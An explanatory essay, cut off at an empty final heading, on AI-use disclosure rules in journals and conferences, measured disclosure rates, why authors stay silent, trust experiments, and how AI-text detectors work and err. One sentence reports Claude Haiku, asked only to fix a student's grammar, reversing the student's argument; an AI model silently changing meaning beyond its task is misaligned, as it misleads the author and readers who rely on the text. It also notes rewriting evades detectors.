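In 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose some uses of AI that NeurIPS had not required them to disclose in 2025. A reader who finds an AI declaration in one paper and none in another therefore can't conclude that AI was used only in the first, even if both authors were scrupulous. The papers may have appeared at venues with different rules.

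### The standard sentence

Authors who declare AI use usually copy a model statement. In Elsevier's, they fill in the name of the tool and their reason for using it, then state that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility for the published article. Springer Nature and JAMA ask for similar assurances about responsibility.

By signing this, the cardiologist asserts that she looked over ChatGPT's output and changed whatever she thought needed changing. She may have changed nothing, since "as needed" also covers an author who skimmed three paragraphs and left every word alone. She does not assert that she compared the new version with her own or checked that each claim still had the same strength, and she does not tell the reader how much of the wording is ChatGPT's.

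She also promises to answer for the article, so she can't blame ChatGPT if someone finds a mistake. But she already made that promise by signing the paper. The JAMA Network's statement, which NISO quotes, covers all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". Readers also take a byline to mean that the author chose the words and held the views before she read them on the screen, but her disclosure doesn't establish either.

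The form's blank for why the tool was used is also a weakness, because authors fill it with what they wanted from the tool, which may not be what the tool did. Claude Haiku was told to fix a student's grammar and reversed the student's reason for opposing self-driving cars. "In order to correct the grammar" would have been a truthful entry on the form but would have misled readers.

*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) calls this "paper compliance", meaning that authors satisfy the rule with wording nobody can check. Of the 14 disclosures it examined, eight only acknowledged AI use in vague terms, five described the use in more detail, and one documented the model and workflow well enough for a reader to trace part of what happened. The articles came from a sample chosen to illustrate the pattern, so the proportions are only suggestive. The cardiologist could write a better statement,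 saying that ChatGPT reworded three paragraphs of the discussion and that she compared the versions line by line and restored two qualifications it had dropped. If she had made that comparison, writing the statement would take her a few minutes.

### Penalties for silence

ICMJE says that failure to disclose "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances" but doesn't specify which. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* calls for each case to be assessed individually. An editor may inform the author's institution, publish an expression of concern (a public warning that a paper is in doubt) during an investigation, and retract the paper if the investigation proves misconduct.

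The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, takes the same position as ICMJE on AI authorship but is blunter about undisclosed AI. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the guidelines COPE revised in August 2025, which say editors should retract papers for "any form of misrepresentation". The examples are deception, fraud, identity theft, fictitious authorship and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)".

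Read literally, this covers the cardiologist's three paragraphs in any journal that required her to declare them. The other examples suggest that COPE had more serious misconduct in mind. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the main reason for the revision was systematic abuse of peer review, such as by paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Retracting a sound clinical trial because an LLM had smoothed its English would fit COPE's wording but probably not its intention. The word "undisclosed" also seems to assume a duty to disclose, which varies by journal. COPE only makes recommendations, and one reader commented under the article that journals hide behind such guidelines instead of treating them as best practice.

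Elsevier's policy sets no specific penalty for failing to disclose AI use. Springer Nature refers AI cases to its ordinary integrity procedures, but it bans using an LLM to generate a paper's core reasoning without disclosure. Conferences can act faster. ICLR announced for 2026 that it would desk-reject (reject without review) papers that made extensive use of LLMs without disclosing it. ICML's *LLM Policy* focuses on reviewers, whom the conference randomly assigns to one of two sets of rules about using LLMs. Reviewers who break their assigned rules risk having their own papers desk-rejected, which is possible because the conference is considering those papers at the same time.

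Journals have less leverage over authors once a paper is published. Glynn (2024) analysed 768 examples of undeclared AI use in the academic literature and found that journals had corrected very few of them, often inadequately. He argues that publishers must at least enforce their rules when they can detect a breach. With so few corrections, authors have little reason to fear the written penalties for not disclosing AI use.

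### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require AI disclosures, and its editor, Yale cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, explained why in a 2026 editorial. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* (2026), Stephen Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, writes that Krumholz holds authors responsible for what they publish and thinks AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section. Turner agrees and raises several objections of his own to disclosures.

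He doubts that a disclosure helps anyone judge a paper. Reviewers still have to check whether the results support the conclusions, and he thinks people cite the wrong paper or mis-specify a model at least as often as an AI does. He also thinks nobody can enforce the rule, so honest authors end up explaining themselves while dishonest ones leave the box unchecked. An AI-text detector analyzes wording, so it can't establish whether someone asked an LLM for an argument and then wrote every sentence herself.

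Being honest about AI use may also hurt authors. Turner expects reviewers to be suspicious of a paper before they start reading it if they are told that AI helped with it, and to suspect a lie if they are told that it didn't. He cites an experiment in which readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped write it, though he concedes that this was not a study of peer review.

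His last objection is that the rules will become outdated, as a 1990s requirement to declare spellchecking would have. He thinks correcting typos or grammar needs no declaration, but people won't agree on where the duty should begin between that and having an LLM write the whole discussion section. Once most writing involves some AI, readers will learn very little from a yes-or-no answer.

Turner nevertheless makes his own students disclose AI use because he wants to know what they practised, but he is increasingly unsure how much he learns from their disclosures.

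Tiffany Leung of JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, defends disclosure in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (2026). She compares it to declaring funding or a conflict of interest, which gives editors and reviewers what they need to judge a manuscript fairly. Submissions are increasing and reviewers have little time. If authors specify what the AI did, where, and who verified the results, reviewers can focus on the parts that need attention. She agrees with Turner that vague blanket statements are of little use, and advises authors to disclose when in doubt, because an omission is harder to explain if it is discovered later.

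Leung's best examples concern AI that generated, processed or analysed data. She, Krumholz and Turner all want authors to describe such use in the methods section, as they would any other instrument. They still disagree about disclosing help with the writing, and there Leung's argument is weaker. A reviewer who learns that an LLM drafted the discussion has reason to look harder at the citations and at how strongly the authors state their claims. But if careful authors disclose and careless ones don't, the reviewer will give this extra attention to the papers that need it least.

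Turner makes a strong point about enforcement but overstates it when he calls enforcement impossible. Elsevier advises authors to keep their prompts and drafts, which an editor with a specific suspicion could request. This won't catch an author who deletes the logs, and nobody can run such checks on every paper. Data-sharing rules are easier to enforce because outsiders can see when a dataset is missing. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, reports that *Science* worked with the company DataSeer to evaluate whether its papers comply with its rule on sharing data and code.

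The worry that disclosure requirements will become outdated applies mainly to yes-or-no declarations. Even if everyone uses an LLM to fix commas, an author can still usefully report that one wrote her first draft. Publishers have not started to relax their rules, although the comparison with spellcheckers suggests they would. Springer Nature has just withdrawn its exemption for copy-editing.

For readers, a rule that authors often ignore may be worse than no rule. A JACC reader who knows the journal's policy will infer nothing from a missing statement, but a reader of a journal that requires disclosure may take silence to mean that the authors wrote every word. One remedy is to require every author to answer a question about AI use, as many people consulted on the draft reporting standard wanted. Since October 2026, an update to the policy first issued by JMIR Publications (2023) has required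 authors to answer a dedicated question about generative AI when they submit a paper and again when they resubmit it. An author who wants to hide her use of an LLM must then give a false answer instead of just omitting a statement. Nobody can verify the answer from the text alone, but an editor who later finds that it was false has a much clearer case against her.

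## How often authors disclose, and why most do not

Most leading journals now require authors to disclose AI use, but very few papers carry a disclosure. He and Bu (2025) measured this gap in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which *PNAS* published in February 2026. They studied 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citations, and 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on AI use in writing: 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI use, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

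### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

He and Bu also obtained the full text of 164,579 papers. They searched for passages that mentioned AI tools, then had an LLM judge whether each passage disclosed the authors' use of AI for writing, rather than described AI in their research. Of the 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing.

The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford's report in *The Scientist*, gives the starting rate as about 0.1%. That is the average for the whole period, and a rate that rose steadily must have started below its average. These percentages represent very few papers. In He and Bu's sample of about 40,000 papers from 2023, 0.01% of one quarter's papers is a single paper, and 0.43% of their 4,513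 papers from 2025 is about 19.

The rate across all journals is probably higher, because He and Bu could mostly download only papers that are free to read. For *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) assembled 12,866 articles from engineering journals and weighted them to represent the field. Most were drawn at random, and many were behind a subscription. Cokyasar read every disclosure statement his search found. No article from before 2023 had one. The share of articles with one was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

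Elsevier, which has its own AI declaration form for authors, published 79 of the 98 articles with a statement. Of its 2025 articles in the sample, 7.0% had one, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar concludes that the figures largely reflect where publishers ask authors to declare. Even at Elsevier, 93% of the 2025 articles had no statement.

### Estimating AI use from word counts

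A low disclosure rate would be unremarkable if few authors used AI, so He and Bu needed an estimate of AI use that doesn't depend on authors admitting it. They used a method developed by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which treats a large body of text as a mixture. Let P be how often a word occurs in human writing, Q how often it occurs in AI writing, and *a* the share of the text that comes from AI. The word should then occur in the mixture with frequency

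(1 − *a*)P + *a*Q.

Suppose people use a certain word in 1% of their sentences and an LLM uses it in 5%. If the word appears in 1.8% of the sentences in a set of abstracts, and *a* is the share of those sentences that the LLM wrote, then 1.8 = 1 + 4*a*, so *a* is 20%.

With many words, each points to a slightly different value of *a*, and the method picks the value that makes all the observed counts together most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate. It needs a lot of text. If 18 sentences out of 1,000 contain the word, that result is only 1.7 times as probable when *a* is 20% as when it is 10%, which is hardly any evidence. If 1,800 out of 100,000 contain it, the ratio grows to about 10²³. This is why the method can estimate AI use across thousands of abstracts but can't show that any one author used AI. He and Bu applied it to the adjectives in abstracts.

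The estimate depends on the accuracy of P and Q. If people have picked up the word from reading AI text and now use it in 1.4% of their own sentences, the same 1.8% implies that only 11% of the text is AI-written. If newer LLMs use the word in only 3% of sentences, it implies 40%. Cokyasar's word counts are relevant to both possibilities. In engineering abstracts, 31 words associated with LLMs appeared 82% more often from March 2023 to the end of 2025 than their earlier trend predicted. Four equally formal words appeared 16% less often than predicted, so authors had not simply become more formal. But the favoured words keep changing. Between the first and second halves of 2025, use of "showcase" fell by 34% and use of "paradigm" rose by 78%.

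He and Bu checked their estimates with three other methods. Two also rely on word frequencies, and their results correlated closely with the main estimate (0.94 and 0.98). The third, a commercial AI-text detector called ZeroGPT, agreed less well (0.66). Every method found the upward trend, so it is hard to doubt, but the exact level is less certain.

In He and Bu's study, AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. The estimated share rose by an average of roughly 4% a month in journals with a policy and 6% in those without (0.042 and 0.059 on a logarithmic scale). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.72), but the test compared only a few dozen monthly figures and could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some may have done so too recently to affect the papers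 in the study.

The bigger problem is that almost none of these policies tried to reduce AI use. They allowed it and asked authors to report it, so a policy could succeed even if AI use rose as fast as at other journals. He and Bu acknowledge this in their discussion, although their title suggests otherwise. The count of disclosures is a better test, and the policies do poorly on that too. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in those journals, which is about what one would expect if policies made no difference. This comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

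He and Bu divide their estimate of AI use by the disclosure rate and get about 40 to 1 for the first quarter of 2025. They describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. But their method estimates the share of text written by AI, not the share of papers that used it. The ratio implies an estimate of 17%, which could mean that AI wrote 17% of the abstracts outright or a third of the wording in half of them. If the AI text is spread more thinly, more authors used it and the gap between use and disclosure is larger. Better coverage of subscription journals would shrink the gap. Had 3.7% of papers carried a disclosure, as in Cokyasar's 2025 sample, the ratio would have been nearer 5 to 1.

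### What authors tell editors

Authors might be more open on a submission form than in print, because only the journal sees it. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined the 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 of its journals received between then and November. Authors disclosed AI use for 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. Of those who disclosed, 87% had used AI to improve their writing, 7.5% to translate and 1% to write code.

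Surveys from around that time found that 50% to 76% of researchers used AI in their research. Cokyasar cites a Wiley survey of 2,430 researchers in August 2025, in which 84% used AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. In a Springer Nature survey of more than 10,000 researchers in March 2026, nearly half said they often used AI to gather information and edit.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5.7%. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may not have used it on a particular manuscript, or may have used it only to find papers, not to write. But the BMJ manuscripts had nearly nine authors on average, and a single user among them is enough to make a paper AI-assisted. If authors reported every use, longer author lists should have meant more disclosures. Instead, AlFayyad and colleagues found that the odds of disclosure fell by 1% with each extra author.

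Few authors declare AI use even when journals ask every author directly. The JAMA Network journals have required authors to answer questions about AI since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in only 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%, and later to as much as 6%, according to *Author AI Disclosure*, their reply to a reader's letter. JMIR's new compulsory question may therefore give editors a clearer case against authors who answer falsely without making many more authors answer truthfully.

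A few researchers have compared disclosures with the results of AI-text detectors on the same papers. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to its journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, report that the detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT. The association required disclosure, but fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use, according to *Nature*, as cited in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

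Few papers include a disclosure of AI use, and detectors do not flag most of those that do. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a detector on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195 as containing AI text, and six of those included a disclosure that an LLM was used for writing. Another nine articles had a disclosure but were not flagged. In *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, about one in eight flagged papers had a disclosure, and about one in seven papers with a disclosure was flagged.

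Some of this mismatch has innocent explanations. An economist may disclose using AI to clean data, which leaves no trace in the prose, and detectors can miss light editing. But disclosures do little to help readers tell which papers an LLM wrote.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which had threatened to reject papers for undisclosed extensive use of AI, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. Computer scientists are probably more at ease with AI than doctors are, and ICLR gave authors a place for the statement and a reason to write one.

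High disclosure rates don't guarantee informative disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 95 ICLR submissions, which did not come from a shared set of authors, contained the same three-paragraph disclosure word for word. It states that the LLM had no part in the ideas, methodology or experimental design. This may be true of some of the papers, but nobody wrote it to describe all 95. A detector flagged the disclosure as AI-generated.

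### How little a reader can infer from silence

What a missing statement tells a reader depends on the share of papers whose authors used AI, *u*, and the share of those users who disclose it, *d*. If nobody discloses AI use that didn't happen, the chance that a paper without a statement involved AI is

P(AI | silence) = *u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*).

The numerator is the share of all papers whose authors used AI and didn't mention it. The denominator is the share of all papers without a statement, whether or not the authors used AI.

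Suppose authors used AI on 20% of papers and disclosed it in 2.5% of those. Of 1,000 papers, 200 would involve AI, and five of those would have a disclosure statement. Of the 995 papers without a statement, 195, or 19.6%, would involve AI. Finding no statement should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of AI use only from 20% to 19.6%.

The same calculation works with measured disclosure rates, but the share of users has to be assumed:

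| Papers with a disclosure | Assumed share of papers involving AI | Chance that a paper without one involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the illustration) | 20% | 19.6% |
| 5.7% (BMJ manuscripts, 2024) | 50% | 47% |
| 5.7% (BMJ manuscripts, 2024) | 76% | 75% |
| 64% (ICLR 2026) | 80% | 44% |

At ICLR, a missing disclosure statement lowers the chance that a paper involved AI from 80% to 44%, which still leaves the reader close to guessing. In general, a missing statement multiplies the odds that a paper involved AI by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of AI users who disclose, so it is informative only when most users disclose. Lowering the chance from 20% to 5% would require nearly four in five users to disclose. If half of all papers involved AI, reaching 5% would require about 95% of users to disclose.

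These calculations count all AI use equally, but most readers care more about whether an LLM drafted a paper than whether it corrected the punctuation. The formula also works for drafting if *u* and *d* refer only to authors who had an LLM draft their text. Nobody has measured *d* for these authors. They may disclose less often than other users because they have more to lose by disclosing.

### Why authors stay silent

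Many authors don't think they have anything to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, near the midpoint. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, but writing or editing code scored 2.96, and editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. So a researcher who has ChatGPT polish her prose and doesn't mention it may be breaking her journal's rule, but many of her colleagues would think that reasonable.

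Respondents' ratings also depended on how much of the work the person did. They rose by about half a point when the AI did most of it under loose supervision, and fell by about as much when the author did most of it and checked the AI's output closely. An author who believes she supervises her chatbot closely will tend to think she need not disclose. Respondents also disagreed widely, so it is hard to set a threshold that most researchers would consider fair.

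Authors mostly disclose the uses of AI that their colleagues think least need disclosing. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Most of the difference is probably because editing is far more common, but editing is also the easiest use to admit.

The rules leave authors room for such judgements. The JAMA researchers suggested that the disclosure rates they found were low because authors differ about which uses they should disclose. Editors of medical education journals also think it is unclear when and how to disclose, according to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026). Alex Glynn, who studied undeclared AI use in the literature, told Bradford that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundary.

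Disclosing AI use also takes effort, which grows as AI becomes part of every task. Avi Staiman argues in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) that early adopters would find it almost as hard to document their AI use as to document every Google search. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which possible reasons for not disclosing included researchers' own judgement that their use was appropriate and a sense that using AI had become normal.

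Authors who know they should disclose also know that nothing is likely to happen if they don't. Staiman lists policies that "lack teeth" among the reasons authors don't disclose, and Glynn supports him, finding that journals had corrected few cases. He and Bu's data include two journals that allow AI without requiring disclosure. The editors of one, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, say they don't require it because they cannot screen for AI consistently.

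Finally, He and Bu suggest that authors fear disclosure will bring harsher review, doubts about whether the ideas are theirs, and damage to their reputation. Staiman, who runs an editing business, says many researchers he speaks with regard AI writing as close to plagiarism, so they try to make it undetectable instead of declaring it. His company has had a surge of requests to "de-AI" texts that an LLM wrote or translated. A disclosure rule can therefore encourage concealment if it convinces authors that AI use is shameful but not that they will be caught.

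Authors who don't write in their first language have an extra reason not to disclose. An author who declares that an LLM translated her paper also tells reviewers that she is probably not a native English speaker, and Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that this could reinforce reviewers' existing biases. They suggest hiding such disclosures until reviewers have made their decision.

Glynn has little patience with fear of stigma as an excuse for not disclosing AI use. He compares silence about AI to silence about a conflict of interest, and where He and Bu speak of authors' "cautious approach", Glynn says, "I would describe it as a lie." That is fair to an author who ticks "no" on a form after having ChatGPT draft her introduction, but harsh on one who had it fix small grammatical errors and honestly believed that this didn't count. Published disclosure rates don't distinguish between the two.

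### What readers do when they are told

Experiments suggest that the fear of stigma is well founded. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested how admitting AI use affects trust in a person. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to a University of Arizona account of the work (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

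Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference, and people who often used AI themselves also lost trust. Only exposure by somebody else, for example with an AI-text detector, damaged trust more than disclosure did.

Suppose an author cares only about being trusted, and being caught hiding AI use would lose her twice as much trust as disclosing it. Silence is then the better choice unless her chance of being caught is above one half, and for most authors it is far lower. If being caught would lose her five times as much trust, the chance still has to exceed one in five for disclosure to be better. Journals could change this calculation by checking more papers or by making disclosure less damaging, but harsher penalties alone will do little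 while hardly anyone is caught.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons disclosure lowers trust. They analysed written interviews for the concerns people raise about AI use, then tested three of them in an experiment with an imagined scenario and replicated the result. Disclosure strengthened the impressions that using AI is not how people normally do such work, that the person was less committed to the job, and that the work was less authentically theirs. These impressions in turn lowered trust.

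If this is right, the penalty should shrink once most people admit to using AI, because doing so will presumably seem less abnormal. But the penalty may not disappear, since a reader may still think that someone who had an LLM write a letter of condolence took less trouble over it, however common that becomes.

Other researchers have found similar penalties for texts. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a message and varied what they said about who wrote it. They found what they call an "AI penalty" whether an AI had written the whole message or only assisted. *AI disclosure dilemma*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes two 2022 experiments in which people believed news less if they thought AI had written it.

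But a reader can lose trust in a writer and still accept the argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message, and rated their support again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

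The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, and at the low end of that interval the AI label reduced the gain by 1.73 points, less than a fifth of the message's effect. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Participants' ratings of the message's accuracy and their willingness to share it did not differ significantly either.

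The researchers chose topics on which people are easy to persuade, so that any effect of the label would be easier to detect. But the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can weigh without knowing the author. A personal story might lose more of its persuasive effect if readers learned that an AI had written it. Older participants were an exception, as their opinions shifted about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Opinions about AI may also have changed since the experiment took place in July 2024.

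Earlier results on persuasion were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent, but they didn't rate the advice as worse and were just as willing to use it. This matches the difference between Gallegos's results and those of Schilke and Reimann, who asked about trust in the person, not the content. It also fits the argument that text needs a trustworthy author only when readers can't judge its claims for themselves.

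A reviewer of a scientific paper can assess the statistics without trusting the authors, but must take their word that they collected the data as they describe. Experiments with scientific abstracts have found more favourable effects of disclosure than most other experiments. Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise 2026 work by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated abstracts with various disclosures. Abstracts described as written by a person and edited by an LLM scored highest for clarity, above those described as involving no AI, while those described as wholly LLM-written scored lowest on quality and trust. Readers speculated about who had written an abstract when it had no disclosure, and adding one ended the speculation and led them to trust the abstract more.

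That contradicts Schilke and Reimann's finding that even a disclosure of proofreading lowers trust. The most likely explanation is that readers began with different assumptions. Trust can fall when a disclosure makes people think of AI for the first time, but readers of a 2026 abstract probably suspect AI already, so learning that an LLM edited the text can reassure them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 readers of AI-assisted news, also found that not every disclosure lowers trust. It compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

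If suspicion keeps spreading, authors who used AI lightly will have more reason to admit it, because readers who see no statement will assume something worse. But authors who had an LLM write everything can make the same admission of light use, and 95 sets of authors at ICLR have already shown how easily people can copy a disclosure. Readers can reward honest disclosures only if they or an editor can sometimes detect false ones.

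## How a claim of human authorship can be checked

An editor who doubts a byline needs evidence other than the author's word. She can run the text through a detector, which analyzes the wording; ask for drafts and version histories, which show how the text was written; or look for a certificate or digital signature, which shows what someone was willing to sign.

### How a detector works

An AI-text detector labels a text, for example as "human" or "AI", and usually gives a score. Early detectors mostly measured perplexity, which is how unlikely each word is, according to a language model, given the words before it. LLMs mostly generate likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Binoculars, a detector of this type that researchers still use, divides a text's perplexity by a baseline, which measures how unlikely one language model's predictions are according to another at the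 same points in the text. The baseline corrects for unusual subjects, which can raise the perplexity of AI text and make it look human.

Pangram is a classifier, a neural network trained on examples. Its developers described the training in a 2024 technical report. They collected human texts, had LLMs write a counterpart to each on the same subject and at a similar length, and trained the network to tell the two kinds apart. Because the texts in each pair share a subject and are similar in length, the network has to rely on how they are written. The developers then ran it on many more human texts and retrained it with the ones it had wrongly labeled AI added. Recent versions judge a document passage by passage and label the whole human, mixed or AI.

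A plagiarism checker can show an accused student the page she copied. An AI detector has no comparable evidence to show her, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so she can't check its verdict. General-purpose LLMs give her a little more to check. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models whether a person or an AI had written a text. The best models were about as accurate as the detector Pangram, and they quoted the passages they relied on.

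But their reasons are not always good. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date from before LLMs existed. When it argued this about human drafts that an AI had reworded, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

### Error rates in 2026

A detector can flag a human text as AI-written (a false positive) or miss an AI-written one. Several teams measured both errors in 2026. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, used 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used web pages archived before 2022, when hardly anybody wrote web pages with LLMs. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays from applicants to an American master's programme, some of them written before ChatGPT. For *Why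 AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues took abstracts of scholarly papers from 2013 to 2015 and had an LLM write new abstracts from the same papers.

| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | AI texts | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 9,687 English documents | None | Wholly AI-written documents | 97% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 4 | 20,100 web pages, 2019–21 | 2 (0.01%) | Non-English texts by LLMs of about 2023 | 71% |
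| Isley and colleagues | 3.1 | Application essays, 2020–22 | About 0.1% | None available | – |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | None | Abstracts written from the full paper | 97% |

If the false positive rate were 0.03%, a test of 9,687 texts would still find no false positives about one time in twenty, so finding none doesn't prove that the rate is zero. But the tests agree well enough to say that Pangram rarely calls ordinary English prose AI-written and catches nearly all English text that an LLM wrote from start to finish. It is weaker in other languages. Its developers also don't intend it to judge AI translations or reference sections, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026).

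The 0.1% figure for application essays counts only those labeled "AI". If "mixed" counts too, Pangram 3.1 flagged between 1.4% and 2.8% of the essays, depending on the year. Each applicant submitted several essays, so between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one flagged, though ChatGPT could not have helped them. Version 4 did far better on web pages, even with "mixed" counted. That may be because the program has improved, or because application essays are unusually polished.

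Error rates also depend on the detection program. Pangram's developers have released a smaller model that anyone can run. Visokay and colleagues set it to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection, but at that setting it flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 old web pages, or 8%. The commercial version flagged none of those 1,593. So an error rate measured for one program, or on one kind of text, may be badly wrong for another.

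### Non-native writers and polished text

Many people distrust detectors because of a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who tested seven of them on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Much of this is due to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so their writing has low perplexity, as LLM text does.

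That pattern doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech learners' essays were on average less predictable than those of native speakers. It also doesn't seem to hold for the best current detectors. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English test. The applicants knew enough English to apply for a master's degree in the United States, so the finding may not extend to beginners. The evidence that detectors misclassify autistic writers is still anecdotal.

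Text that a person wrote and an LLM then polished is harder to judge. Karr and colleagues had an LLM improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero, its best-known competitor, flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues treat this as a failure, because many universities and journals allow such help. But the LLM had chosen much of the wording, so the detectors were right about that. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the LLM had written the paper. Pangram might well give the cardiologist's three "improved" paragraphs the same label as a wholly generated discussion section.

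Nobody has settled how much AI editing turns human text into AI text. Pangram's developers count a text as AI-assisted only once the edits pass a certain threshold. Desai and colleagues used collections that count any text an LLM has touched as AI-assisted, including some in which it had changed about 2% of the words. They left Pangram out of that comparison because answers that were right by its developers' definition would have been wrong by the collections' definition. Rewriting an AI text can also make a detector less likely to flag it.

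### An AI's ideas in a person's words

Suppose the bus driver asks an LLM for the best case against driverless taxis, reads it, and then writes her article from memory. She wrote every sentence, but the argument came from the LLM. A detector like Pangram will correctly classify the article as human-written because it analyzes only wording. Improving the detector would not reveal the LLM's contribution, because that contribution is not in the wording.

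Another type of program looks for an LLM's ideas instead. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector trained to judge whether a person or an AI decided what a text would say, regardless of who chose the words. To test it, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write short stories and reduced each to an outline. Seventeen computer scientists then wrote 50 stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. They worked in person so that they would be less tempted to ask an AI for help. The detector recognised the ideas as an AI's in 68% of the stories. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

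These results are impressive, but they only cover fiction. The LLM invented the characters and the plot, and the writers followed its outline closely. Nobody has yet run the same test on opinion articles, where thousands of people may already make the same argument. A reader can't infer much about authorship from seeing a familiar case against driverless taxis.

The models cited explicitly stated themes and morals as signs of an AI's ideas, and precise factual detail as a sign of a person's. If the bus driver added what she has seen from the driver's seat to the LLM's argument, her article would look more human by these criteria, and more of it would be her own.

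### What a flag proves

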